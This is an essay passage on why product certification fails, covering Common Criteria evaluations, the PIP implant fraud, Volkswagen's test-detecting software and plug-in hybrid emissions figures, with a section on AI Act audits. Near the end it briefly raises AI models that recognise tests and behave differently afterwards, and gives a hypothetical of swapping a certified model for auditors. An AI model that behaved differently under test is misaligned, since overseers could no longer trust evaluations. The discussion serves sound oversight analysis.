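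*Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the official report on the evaluation from NIAP, the US body that runs the scheme, calls the environment relatively benign but adds that users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to bypass the controls. This can be consistent with the profile, because users may try to bypass controls without being skilled or persistent attackers. Suppose a company keeps its payroll files on Windows 2000, and an office assistant who has no permission clicks on the payroll folder out of curiosity. Windows should refuse access, and the evaluation gives good reason to think that it will. The certificate is little help against a skilled intruder who spends weeks looking for a way past the permissions, because the profile was not written for such attackers.

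Suppose a payroll clerk who has permission to open the managing director's file does so out of curiosity. Windows correctly displays it. The profile usefully requires that each user have a unique identity and that the system record security-relevant actions for administrators to review. The evaluators tested the recording, but the profile assumes that administrators will do the reviewing.

A stricter profile could have covered the skilled intruder, although Windows 2000 might then have failed. A different kind of check might have helped with the clerk. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) discusses a 1970 report by a US Defense Department task force. The report recommended certifying both the design of a computer system and each installation, including the operating procedures and administrative structure of the organisation in charge. Common Criteria adopted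 only the certification of designs. An inspector who visited the payroll office could have asked who read the log and how often.

A buyer who saw EAL4 on the certificate and had not read the profile could easily mistake it for a grade of safety. The profile required only EAL3. Microsoft went one level higher, which meant that the laboratory examined the same modest requirements more rigorously. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists, who in his view slightly exaggerated the levels because they feared people would think assurance was impossibly difficult.

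### What a patch does to a certificate

The certificate covered Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, Q326886. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the same versions. An administrator who installed the next security fix was therefore running a version that nobody had evaluated.

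The sec-certs database entry *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886* lists the certificate as valid from October 2002 to September 2012. Anyone who kept the certified configuration for that whole period would have missed every fix Microsoft released after the evaluation. Sensible administrators installed the fixes and gave up the certified configuration, which almost certainly made their computers safer. They had some assurance about the fixes because the evaluation included an extra requirement, "systematic flaw remediation". The laboratory had examined how Microsoft dealt with flaws in general, but not any later fix.

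Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can cover a minor change to a certified product with a maintenance update, while a major change needs a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products with a vulnerability discovered after certification. In one case the vulnerable feature apparently stayed in the product, and the vendor revised the instructions so that customers would keep it switched off. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential document.

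Three years after its product was certified, another vendor issued an update to fix three flaws that had been public before the certification. The evaluator could have found them by searching a public database.

### Flaws in certified chips

The German manufacturer Infineon makes security chips for passports, bank cards and computers. In October 2017, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) disclosed a flaw in how many of these chips generated encryption keys. An attacker could calculate a private key from the public one without touching the device. The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 and above.

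At least a billion chips had the flaw, including those in 800,000 Estonian identity cards, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). People used the cards to sign documents and log in to nearly 5,000 services. The authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that Estonia suspended the digital credentials on 760,000 cards on 3 November 2017, and that cardholders had updated about 330,000 cards a month later. The authority stated in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* that it knew of no case in which anyone had abused the flaw. Estonia got the useful information from the researchers, and neither the vendor nor the official international channels had warned it properly.

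Certified products are often built from other certified products, so a flaw in one can also affect those that depend on it. Janovsky and colleagues mapped these links and found that the certified product with the most dependents was an Infineon chip with the 2017 flaw. 77 other certified products depended on it, either directly or through intermediate products.

A better evaluation could probably have found this flaw. The researchers discovered it by studying the statistical properties of many keys that the chips had produced, without needing to take the chip or its software apart. Any laboratory with a sample chip could have generated the same kind of data.

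The second flaw is harder to judge. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that someone with physical access to an Infineon chip could extract a secret key used for digital signatures. The affected products included all security keys in the popular YubiKey 5 series with firmware older than version 5.7. NinjaLab, the French company where Roche works, says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The attack also requires expensive equipment and technical skill, and NinjaLab advises people to keep using the affected keys because logging in without one is riskier.

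One researcher found a flaw that about 80 evaluations had missed. Those evaluations were probably not 80 separate searches for it, since Common Criteria lets a laboratory reuse results from an earlier evaluation of a shared component. The German and Dutch authorities also require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months. Repeating an assessment helps if the evaluator looks for something new or knows of new attacks, but a second team that follows the first team's methods is likely to miss the same things.

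When the 2024 flaw was disclosed, Infineon already had a corrected version of its software, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the correction had not yet passed an evaluation. A customer whose contract required a certified chip might have had to choose between a certified chip with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. It added that some products already in use might not be updatable, and that their users would have to manage the risk in other ways.

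### The vendor chooses and pays the evaluator

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who helped found the study of security economics, thought many evaluation failures were to be expected given who pays for the work. In the American scheme that preceded Common Criteria, the National Security Agency evaluated products for the government that would use them. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses a commercial laboratory and pays its fee. Murdoch and colleagues explain that vendors will want a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. A laboratory known for finding awkward problems can therefore lose business, while the product's users bear much of the harm from a missed flaw.

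Microsoft told its customers that they could depend on Common Criteria because independent laboratories did the evaluations. Microsoft did not own the laboratories, but the official report on Windows 2000 states that developers contract with a laboratory and pay it.

Government oversight is supposed to correct the incentive. A public authority decides whether to grant the certificate and can take away a laboratory's licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and they report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing work.

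Card-payment terminals show what can happen without this oversight. In 2008 a Cambridge team that included Murdoch and Anderson showed that criminals could tamper with several widely used terminals to capture customers' card details and PINs. Criminals were already doing something similar. One of the terminals, the Ingenico i3300, had passed what its sellers called a Common Criteria evaluation, against a profile that required it to resist this sort of tampering.

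The researchers asked for the name of the laboratory that had evaluated the i3300 and for its report, but received neither. A licensed laboratory had done the work, but no government authority had ever reviewed it. The British banks' trade association therefore called the terminal "evaluated" rather than "certified". Few people noticed the difference, and even Patel's 2026 review refers to a certified device. Because the terminal was never certified, its failure is weak evidence about full Common Criteria certification. It is much better evidence for Anderson's point about incentives, because the laboratory had little to fear from a public authority that did not know about the evaluation.

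When customers disputed a payment, banks sometimes cited the system's certification as evidence that the customer had been careless or was lying. They often did not disclose the reports behind the certification.

### What the record shows about faults

Individual failures cannot show whether certification makes products safer in general. In the largest attempt to find out, Janovsky and colleagues (2023) matched 5,356 certificates by computer with the main US database of publicly known vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability for 362 of the certified products. The true number is probably higher, because many products have no usable entry in the database.

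Of the matched vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the certification date. The other 41% were already public by then, but vendors may have fixed some of them in the certified version. It is often unclear from the published documents whether they did.

The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder flaws, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation with the number of flaws was −0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products at higher levels tended to have milder flaws. Some individual requirements correlated slightly more strongly, such as the level of vulnerability assessment, at −0.34 with severity.

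This is evidence for rigorous evaluation, but vendors that pay for a high level may also be more careful developers or make simpler products, and the study cannot separate these effects from that of the evaluation. It also leaves out smartcards, because that industry seldom reports flaws to the public database. Smartcards hold most of the active certificates at EAL4 and above, and the Infineon flaws of 2017 and 2024 were in chips of this kind.

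The laboratories' own test results are more direct evidence. The US government requires products that encrypt its data to pass tests of their cryptographic modules, the components that do the encrypting. NIST, the standards agency that runs the testing programme, counted the results for 164 modules in the programme's early years. The laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of them (49%) and documentation errors in 158. Vendors had to deal with the flaws before their modules could be approved. NIST has an interest in showing that its programme works and may have counted generously, but the tests would be worth having even if the true share were somewhat below half.

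Patel describes the same sort of discovery in Common Criteria work. A security target might list twelve encryption options when the product offers nine, or state that the product rejects an outdated protocol that it accepts. The usual remedy is less reassuring, because the vendor can often amend the security target, which makes the certificate accurate but the product no safer.

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate applies to organisations and covers basic precautions such as firewalls, access control and timely software updates. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than others. Part of the gap must come from which organisations apply, because a company that seeks the certificate probably takes security seriously anyway. But applicants would have to differ greatly from other organisations for this to explain the whole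 gap.

Cyber Essentials also makes patching a condition of certification, whereas patches undermined the Windows 2000 certificate. An organisation must install important security updates within 14 days and renew its certificate every year. This is possible because the certificate describes a practice, while a Common Criteria certificate describes a particular version of a product.

### The EU's rules on flaws found after certification

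The EU has tried to reduce the conflict between patches and certificates. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025, and certificates under it normally last at most five years. A certificate holder that learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse how it affects the certified product. If the product may no longer conform, the holder must report this to the certification body and propose a remedy. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

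A vendor can also have its procedure for developing and distributing patches evaluated along with the product. If a critical vulnerability then appears, the vendor may send out the patch while the laboratory is still re-evaluating it. Customers of a chip maker in Infineon's position in 2024 would get the repair sooner.

The EUCC is voluntary unless another law requires it, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with digital elements sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, even if the product was on sale before that date. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then fix vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. A security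 update that lowers the risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged generally does not count as a substantial modification, so a manufacturer can release it without a new conformity assessment.

These duties begin when somebody finds a flaw in the product. The payroll clerk did not need a flaw. Windows opened the salary file correctly, so neither the EUCC nor the Cyber Resilience Act would require Microsoft to do anything about it.

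## PIP breast implants: what a European notified body had to check

A Common Criteria laboratory examines the product itself, whereas the notified body in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) relied on the manufacturer's files and on visits to its factory. PIP, a French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them with the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. The 1993 medical devices directive required a notified body to check PIP's quality system. Manufacturers could choose their notified body, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification group.

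### The substituted gel

TÜV, the notified body, approved PIP's quality system on 22 October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, so TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a certificate 19 days later. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

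The file listed the implants' filling as Nusil-brand gel. Criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. It was industrial silicone not approved for use in the human body, according to the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court. By the time TÜV certified the design, the file's description had therefore not matched many of the implants for over a year.

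The French agency for the safety of health products inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and discovered the substitution. TÜV suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry and several foreign authorities recommended that women have them removed as a precaution. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) puts the number of women who had the implants at about 300,000, while FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* puts it at more than 400,000 in 68 countries. French courts convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud.

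### Why the audits missed it

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Before each one, PIP switched production back to the certified process for a few days and hid all signs of the industrial silicone. The auditors therefore saw a factory operating as the file described.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, TÜV Rheinland (2023) states that the design dossier, manufacturing instructions and batch records PIP gave the auditors were also consistent with the declared gel. An auditor who traced a random batch through these records would have found nothing wrong. Checking 50 batches instead of five would not have helped, because PIP could produce a consistent record for each one.

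In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel but made about 20,000 implants of the certified type. If each implant held 300 grams of gel, six tonnes of filling must have come from somewhere else. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it never added false purchases of Nusil to cover the gap. Anyone who compared the Nusil orders with the number of finished implants could have seen the problem without opening an implant.

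Accounts differ on how close the auditors came to doing so. When a German court referred its case to the EU Court of Justice, it recorded that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records, but the French courts found that auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The French finding is probably more reliable because it draws on what the auditors told criminal investigators.

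TÜV argued that the comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for cancelled orders and gel left over from earlier years. This is a fair description of the work, but a year without any purchases is simpler to check. If PIP had claimed to be using up old stock, the auditors could have asked to see it. They could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered, which the French appeal judges thought would have settled the question.

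TÜV had a better argument about the medical data. According to an official French report it cited, PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' between 2002 and 2007, at a cumulative rate of around 0.04%, with an increase only at the end of 2009. A notified body that waited for reports of harm would have had little evidence to act on for seven years.

### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

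The directive required notified bodies to carry out periodic inspections, but stated only that they "may" make unannounced visits and run tests. Several parties concluded that these measures were optional, and the Court of Justice of the European Union largely agreed in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records.

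But the court limited the notified body's choice. The directive also required the body to withdraw or restrict a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements, and that duty would be "a dead letter" if the body could ignore signs of trouble. The court therefore held that notified bodies must act with due diligence and have "a duty to be alert". Once there is evidence that a device may not comply, they must take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

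The court held that a notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but that national law decides whether they can claim compensation from the notified body. DW reported that the court had found TÜV not responsible for the health risks, which overstates the ruling because the court left that question to the national courts.

One weakness of a duty that begins with evidence is that a body that examines little will find little evidence. The German appeal court in Schmitt's case had held that regular announced visits were enough because nothing had aroused suspicion. The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed her further appeal in June 2017, according to the case history in its *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017).

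### Liability in France and Germany

French courts applied the same test and, over a decade, mostly ruled against TÜV. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in October 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the auditors should have investigated further because they had stated that they checked PIP's raw material records.

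This only partly solves the problem of missing evidence. The auditors had the evidence in front of them because they had gone to the purchasing department. An auditor who never went there might have had a better defence, which would give auditors an incentive to check less.

In February 2021 the same appeal court in Aix, hearing a different group of claims, decided against TÜV. It described this as the first time an appeal court had recognised TÜV's liability in the affair (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). In May, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found TÜV and its French sister company at fault, but only for a limited period, and awarded provisional payments of €3,000 or €6,000 to women whose claims it accepted. An appeal court in Versailles had reached a result more favourable to TÜV in January 2021.

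In May 2023, the Cour de cassation reviewed these judgments and upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. The mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the substitution, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

The court disagreed with the lower courts about when TÜV's responsibility began. The judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began. The judges in Paris had held it responsible only from September 2006, although their own findings showed that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004. The cases went to the appeal court in Lyon, and the parties can appeal its decisions again.

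The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), issued the same day, also deals with how the auditors behaved. They had noted large and recurring departures from the approved quality system, in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints, but played them down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate. They had also grown steadily closer to the company. The criminal courts had treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, and TÜV still stresses this. Both findings can be right, because a careless auditor can also be deceived.

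German courts have moved more slowly. In a 2020 case, a health insurer sought about €50,000 from TÜV for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled out a claim based on TÜV's contract with PIP, because PIP had signed it to get market access, not to protect patients. But it held that a claim for breach of a protective law was possible, and sent the case back to the court in Nuremberg without deciding whether TÜV had done anything wrong.

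### The reform of medical device audits

Two months after the Schmitt ruling, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the 1993 directive in May 2021. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) says the PIP case "heavily influenced" the revision. Several provisions seem to address particular failures at PIP.

As adopted, the regulation requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once every 12 months and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. They must keep the plan for these visits secret from the manufacturer. In connection with each visit, they must test a sample of devices, from the production line or from the market, against the approved documentation. For class III devices, surveillance must include tests of the essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought correspond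 to the number of finished devices, a comparison nobody made in 2004. Generally, a lead auditor may not attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Makers of class III devices must also submit an updated safety report to their notified body every year.

Under these rules, inspectors would very probably have caught PIP as it actually behaved. A company that expects surprise visits can still hide the gel all year round, but that costs more and requires more employees to keep quiet. Five years is also a long time between unannounced visits, and the binding rule is less demanding than the Commission's 2013 recommendation of at least one every three years.

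The benefits of the reform are difficult to measure, because audit reports are normally confidential and a manufacturer that decides not to cheat leaves no record of the decision. The drawbacks are easier to see. Jones Day described a major bottleneck in 2019, with manufacturers struggling to find notified bodies. In 2023 the EU extended the transition period for many devices with certificates under the old directive, until the end of 2027 for class III, largely because notified bodies could not handle all the applications in time. In the short term, stricter assessment therefore kept older, less strict certificates in use for longer.

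### The powers of notified bodies under the AI Act

Annex VII of the AI Act, which applies when a notified body assesses a biometric system, handles surveillance more like the old directive than the reformed one.

| | 1993 directive | Medical Device Regulation, as adopted | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | Periodic, no fixed interval | At least every 12 months | Periodic, no fixed interval |
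| Unannounced visits | Optional without evidence of a problem | At least every five years | Not mentioned |
| Tests of the product | Optional without evidence of a problem | Required on a sample | Required if the provider's own tests are unsatisfactory, otherwise optional |
| Materials checked against output | No general duty | For class III, where appropriate | No equivalent |

The AI Act gives notified bodies considerable access before they issue a certificate. They can examine the training and test data and, if other means of verification have failed, the model itself. During later audits they may test the system again, and the provider must let them into the premises where it develops the system. Courts might well extend the duty of alertness in Schmitt to these bodies, although that ruling interpreted a different law. The EU's general product rules let market surveillance authorities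 inspect without notice, and a public authority found the gel in PIP's case.

PIP's trick would be easy to repeat with software. Suppose a company obtains a certificate for a face recognition system, then saves money by running a smaller, less accurate model for its customers while keeping the certified one on a server for the auditors. The company could switch models in a minute, whereas PIP had to rearrange a factory before each visit.

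A notified body could detect the switch much as it could have detected the gel. It could compare the digital fingerprint of the certified model file with that of the file that handles customers' requests. It could also compare the company's computing bills with the number of searches, since a smaller model uses less computing power. Both checks work only if the notified body inspects the live service unannounced or has records that the company can't easily rewrite. Annex VII permits such tests but does not require them, which leaves much to the diligence of a body that the provider, again, chooses.

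The case does not support the strong argument against prior checks. When TÜV gave its approval in 1997, it could not have detected a fraud that began in 2002. But a laboratory test of one implant from the production line in March 2004 could have revealed the fraud before TÜV certified the design, and an unannounced visit that November could have kept several more years' worth of implants off the market.

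The PIP case is much less informative about misuse by users. The company that held the certificate committed the fraud, while surgeons and patients used the implants as intended. Surprise visits and materials checks show whether a manufacturer is supplying the approved product, but not what customers then do with it.

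## Car emissions: software that recognised the test, and drivers who did not charge

PIP's staff had to rearrange a factory before each audit. Volkswagen got a similar result with software that kept a diesel car's exhaust clean during an emissions test and relaxed the emission controls in ordinary driving. Nobody cheated with plug-in hybrids, but the same approval system still greatly understates their emissions, mainly because drivers charge them much less than the rules assume.

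### How the software recognised a test

Before a new car model goes on sale, a laboratory measures its exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, where the car stays in place while its wheels turn on rollers. The driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. The US city cycle takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.77 km. The sequence and the other test conditions are public, so any independent laboratory can repeat the test and all manufacturers face the same one. This also means that a carmaker knows exactly what conditions its engine computer will encounter during the test.

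Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, reconstructed how Volkswagen's engine software recognised the test. The software treated the car as under test until something ruled a test out. Most versions compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, using up to seven stored profiles, several of which closely matched official test cycles. Once the car had deviated from all of them, the software switched to its road settings. The method could tolerate some errors, because if a commuter happened to drive like the test, the car ran cleanly for a few more minutes, with almost no disadvantage to Volkswagen.

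Among other things, the switch changed how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. More recirculation means less nitrogen oxide, a pollutant linked to smog and asthma, but also more soot, which clogs the particle filter. According to a lawsuit by New York State that Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles, but the rules required 120,000. The company therefore had a reason to limit soot, even though doing so increased nitrogen oxide emissions.

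The researchers searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a likely test detector in 406 of them, spanning eight years. Some versions from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn while the car is being tested on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

Regulators had dealt with a similar case more than a decade before Volkswagen's 2009 models went on sale. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran on a richer, dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, while tests at the time took place with it off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

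### Three cars on Californian roads

The discovery was partly luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, the original aim was to show European lawmakers that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible.

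Engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. On the laboratory cycle, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 g/km, below the limit of about 0.043 g/km. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens.

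The third car mostly stayed at or below the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing wider conclusions from three vehicles. But the other two cars were enough to show that passing the laboratory test did not guarantee low emissions on the road, and that regulators should find out why.

That took another 16 months. Volkswagen gave notice of a voluntary recall in December 2014, and its engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator on 3 September 2015. On 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged in a notice of violation that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The notice covered roughly 482,000 cars, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final US total,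 including models with larger engines, at about 590,000. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

A check before release could have worked, because the software was in the cars when regulators approved them and a road test with portable instruments would have shown its effects.

The certificate application was another chance to catch the software, because US rules required manufacturers to list and justify every device that altered the emission controls (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen could hardly have declared its test detector truthfully. But Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had documented the detector in technical papers under the name "acoustic condition". An engineer with access to those papers could have asked why a setting apparently meant for engine noise compared distance with time.

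### Tests that are harder to predict

A week after its notice, EPA told manufacturers that it would add screening for such devices to its tests. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* describes this as additional evaluations beyond the agency's usual confirmatory testing. On 2 November EPA issued a second notice, for cars with 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen then admitted that all its US diesel models with that engine had contained the device since 2009.

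Even a small change to a test can expose a simple trick. Contag and colleagues found that the diesel Fiat 500X cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, roughly the length of a standard test. A laboratory could have measured the difference by running the car on rollers for an hour. Fiat Chrysler had said its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer does not, strictly, detect one, but the researchers considered it a defeat device, the legal term for equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use.

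European officials were already preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) had compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and 6,400 km. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to a University of Michigan article.

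These results do not show that all the manufacturers cheated as Volkswagen did. Many argued that the law allowed their cars to reduce emission controls in certain conditions, for example to protect the engine. The US and EU definitions of a defeat device were almost identical and contained similar exemptions, but in the US, manufacturers had to disclose and justify these devices when applying for approval. European road tests therefore exposed a weakness in the rules as well as in the laboratory test. If a manufacturer can decide for itself that an exemption applies, it can claim that a car complies even when the car pollutes heavily on the road.

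Unpredictable tests can also give inconsistent results. The third car in California emitted about ten times the limit on hilly roads, while one of the Volkswagens met the limit on parts of a long motorway trip at constant speed. Two testers who choose different routes could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same car. A road test needs rules on hills, weather and driving style, but tighter rules give a manufacturer that wants to cheat more information about the test.

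Inspecting the code is another option. Contag and colleagues estimate that their search program is at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. But it looks for software that compares a journey with known test cycles, so it would not find Fiat's timer. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* offers a seven-step method for outsiders who can test a car but cannot read its code. Each approach makes cheating harder, but no finite set of tests can rule out software that behaves differently afterwards. The same problem arises with AI models that may recognise tests, and a theorem on behaviour after certification formalises it.

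### The assumption behind a plug-in hybrid's official figure

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that its owner can charge from the mains, and a petrol or diesel engine for longer trips. Its official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions depend on how often people drive it on a charged battery. The laboratory can't measure that, so the EU rules supply an assumed share, called the utility factor (UF):

*official emissions = UF × (emissions with a charged battery) + (1 − UF) × (emissions with an empty battery)*

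Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing with a charged battery and 150 g/km with an empty one. If the rules assume that the share of distance driven on a charged battery is 0.8, the official figure is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km. If the real share is 0.3, average emissions are 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 150 = 105 g/km, or 3.5 times the official figure. The laboratory measured both modes correctly, and the car works as it did in the test.

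This can happen without any bad intentions on the driver's part. A sales representative whose employer pays for petrol but not for home electricity has little reason to plug in the company car every evening. Testing more cars, or testing them for longer, would not reveal this.

A longer electric range lowers the official figure further, because the rules assume that drivers of such cars cover more of their distance on the battery. If the assumed share in the example rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the official figure halves to 15 g/km. If the real share stays at 0.3, the car emits seven times its official figure.

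### What the on-board meters recorded

Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines in the EU, including hybrids, have had to carry a meter that records fuel consumption and distance over the car's lifetime. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) analysed data from 617,194 cars registered in 2021. The plug-in hybrids among them averaged 139.5 g/km of CO2 on the road, which was 3.5 times the official figure of 39.5 g/km and only 23% less than ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

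The petrol and diesel cars exceeded their official figures by 21%. Under the EU's previous laboratory test, the gap had reached about 40% by 2017. A more realistic test before sale had therefore roughly halved the error for these cars, whose emissions depend less on their owners' habits, but it could not do the same for plug-in hybrids.

After the Commission removed unsuitable records, the data covered only 7.2% of the cars registered in 2021, and three manufacturers accounted for about three quarters of the plug-in hybrids. Later records from about 8 million cars show an even larger gap. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports from these records that plug-in hybrids exceeded their official emissions by 265% if registered in 2021, 323% if registered in 2022 and 401% (about five times the official figure) if registered in 2023.

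The newest figures show a wider gap. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) reports EU data from 220,000 cars, which emitted an average of 145 g/km on the road against an official 24 g/km. Compared with the Commission's figures for 2021, the official average was 39% lower and the road average slightly higher. The samples differ, so the small rise may mean little, but most of the official improvement clearly did not occur on the road.

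Drivers' habits are the main cause of the gap but not the only one. A study of about a million plug-in hybrids by three German institutes found a real electric share of 25–31%, according to Particle.news' *Real-World Data Show Plug-In Hybrids Use About Four Times the Fuel Claimed*. Even in their mainly electric mode, the cars used about 3 litres of fuel per 100 km, or roughly 70 g of CO2 per km. *Still smoking*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes this partly to electric motors that are too weak for heavy, powerful cars. A more demanding laboratory test could detect that fault. The formula's assumed electric share is therefore badly wrong, and some of its measured inputs are probably too low as well.

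The errors also affect climate policy, because the EU sets manufacturers' CO2 targets in terms of official values. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but that real emissions fell by only 15%. Almost all of the real reduction came from battery-electric cars.

### Correcting the official figures

EU law also requires national authorities to check the official CO2 values of cars already in service, but the detailed procedure dates only from 2023. This check is suited to finding cars that differ from the one the manufacturer submitted for approval. It would do little about drivers who do not charge their plug-in hybrids, because a plug-in hybrid can match its laboratory results in both modes and still emit several times its official average.

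The on-board meters, by contrast, show how people use their cars, and regulators can use the results to correct the formula. The EU planned to lower the assumed electric share of driving in two steps, the first in 2025 and the second from late 2026. The first step raised official emissions, but some manufacturers responded by giving their cars a longer electric range. T&E calculates that this offset three quarters of the increase for the upgraded models.

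T&E regards this as evidence that the correction encourages better cars. A bigger battery does help drivers who charge every night and can now cover a longer commute on electricity, but it is mostly extra weight for those who never plug in. Plug-in hybrids are already relatively heavy, so they use significantly more fuel without regular charging, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

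The second step was due on 29 November 2026. One day earlier, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. It argued that this would reward longer ranges and give manufacturers time to invest, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object. A committee of member states votes on 8 December, according to *Good on Paper* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl.

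The Commission wants to update the assumed share regularly from 2030, using data from the road. According to the EEA, the EU's environment agency, the Commission must also publish a method by the end of 2026 for using such data to adjust each manufacturer's average emissions from 2030. The plans are sensible, but the Commission has known since at least March 2024 that the official figures were wrong by a factor of 3.5. The meters worked, and the delay in using their results is a political choice.

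The data will also become more timely. At first, many cars reported only when they visited a garage, so the records cover 41% of the conventional cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those from 2023. New models approved since 29 November 2026 must send their data to the manufacturer wirelessly. Manufacturers have an interest in low readings and must demonstrate that the meters are accurate. For conventional cars, there is some outside evidence that the meters do not understate fuel use. Drivers who logged their own fuel use on a German website reported a gap of only 11–12%, compared with 18–19% from the meters.

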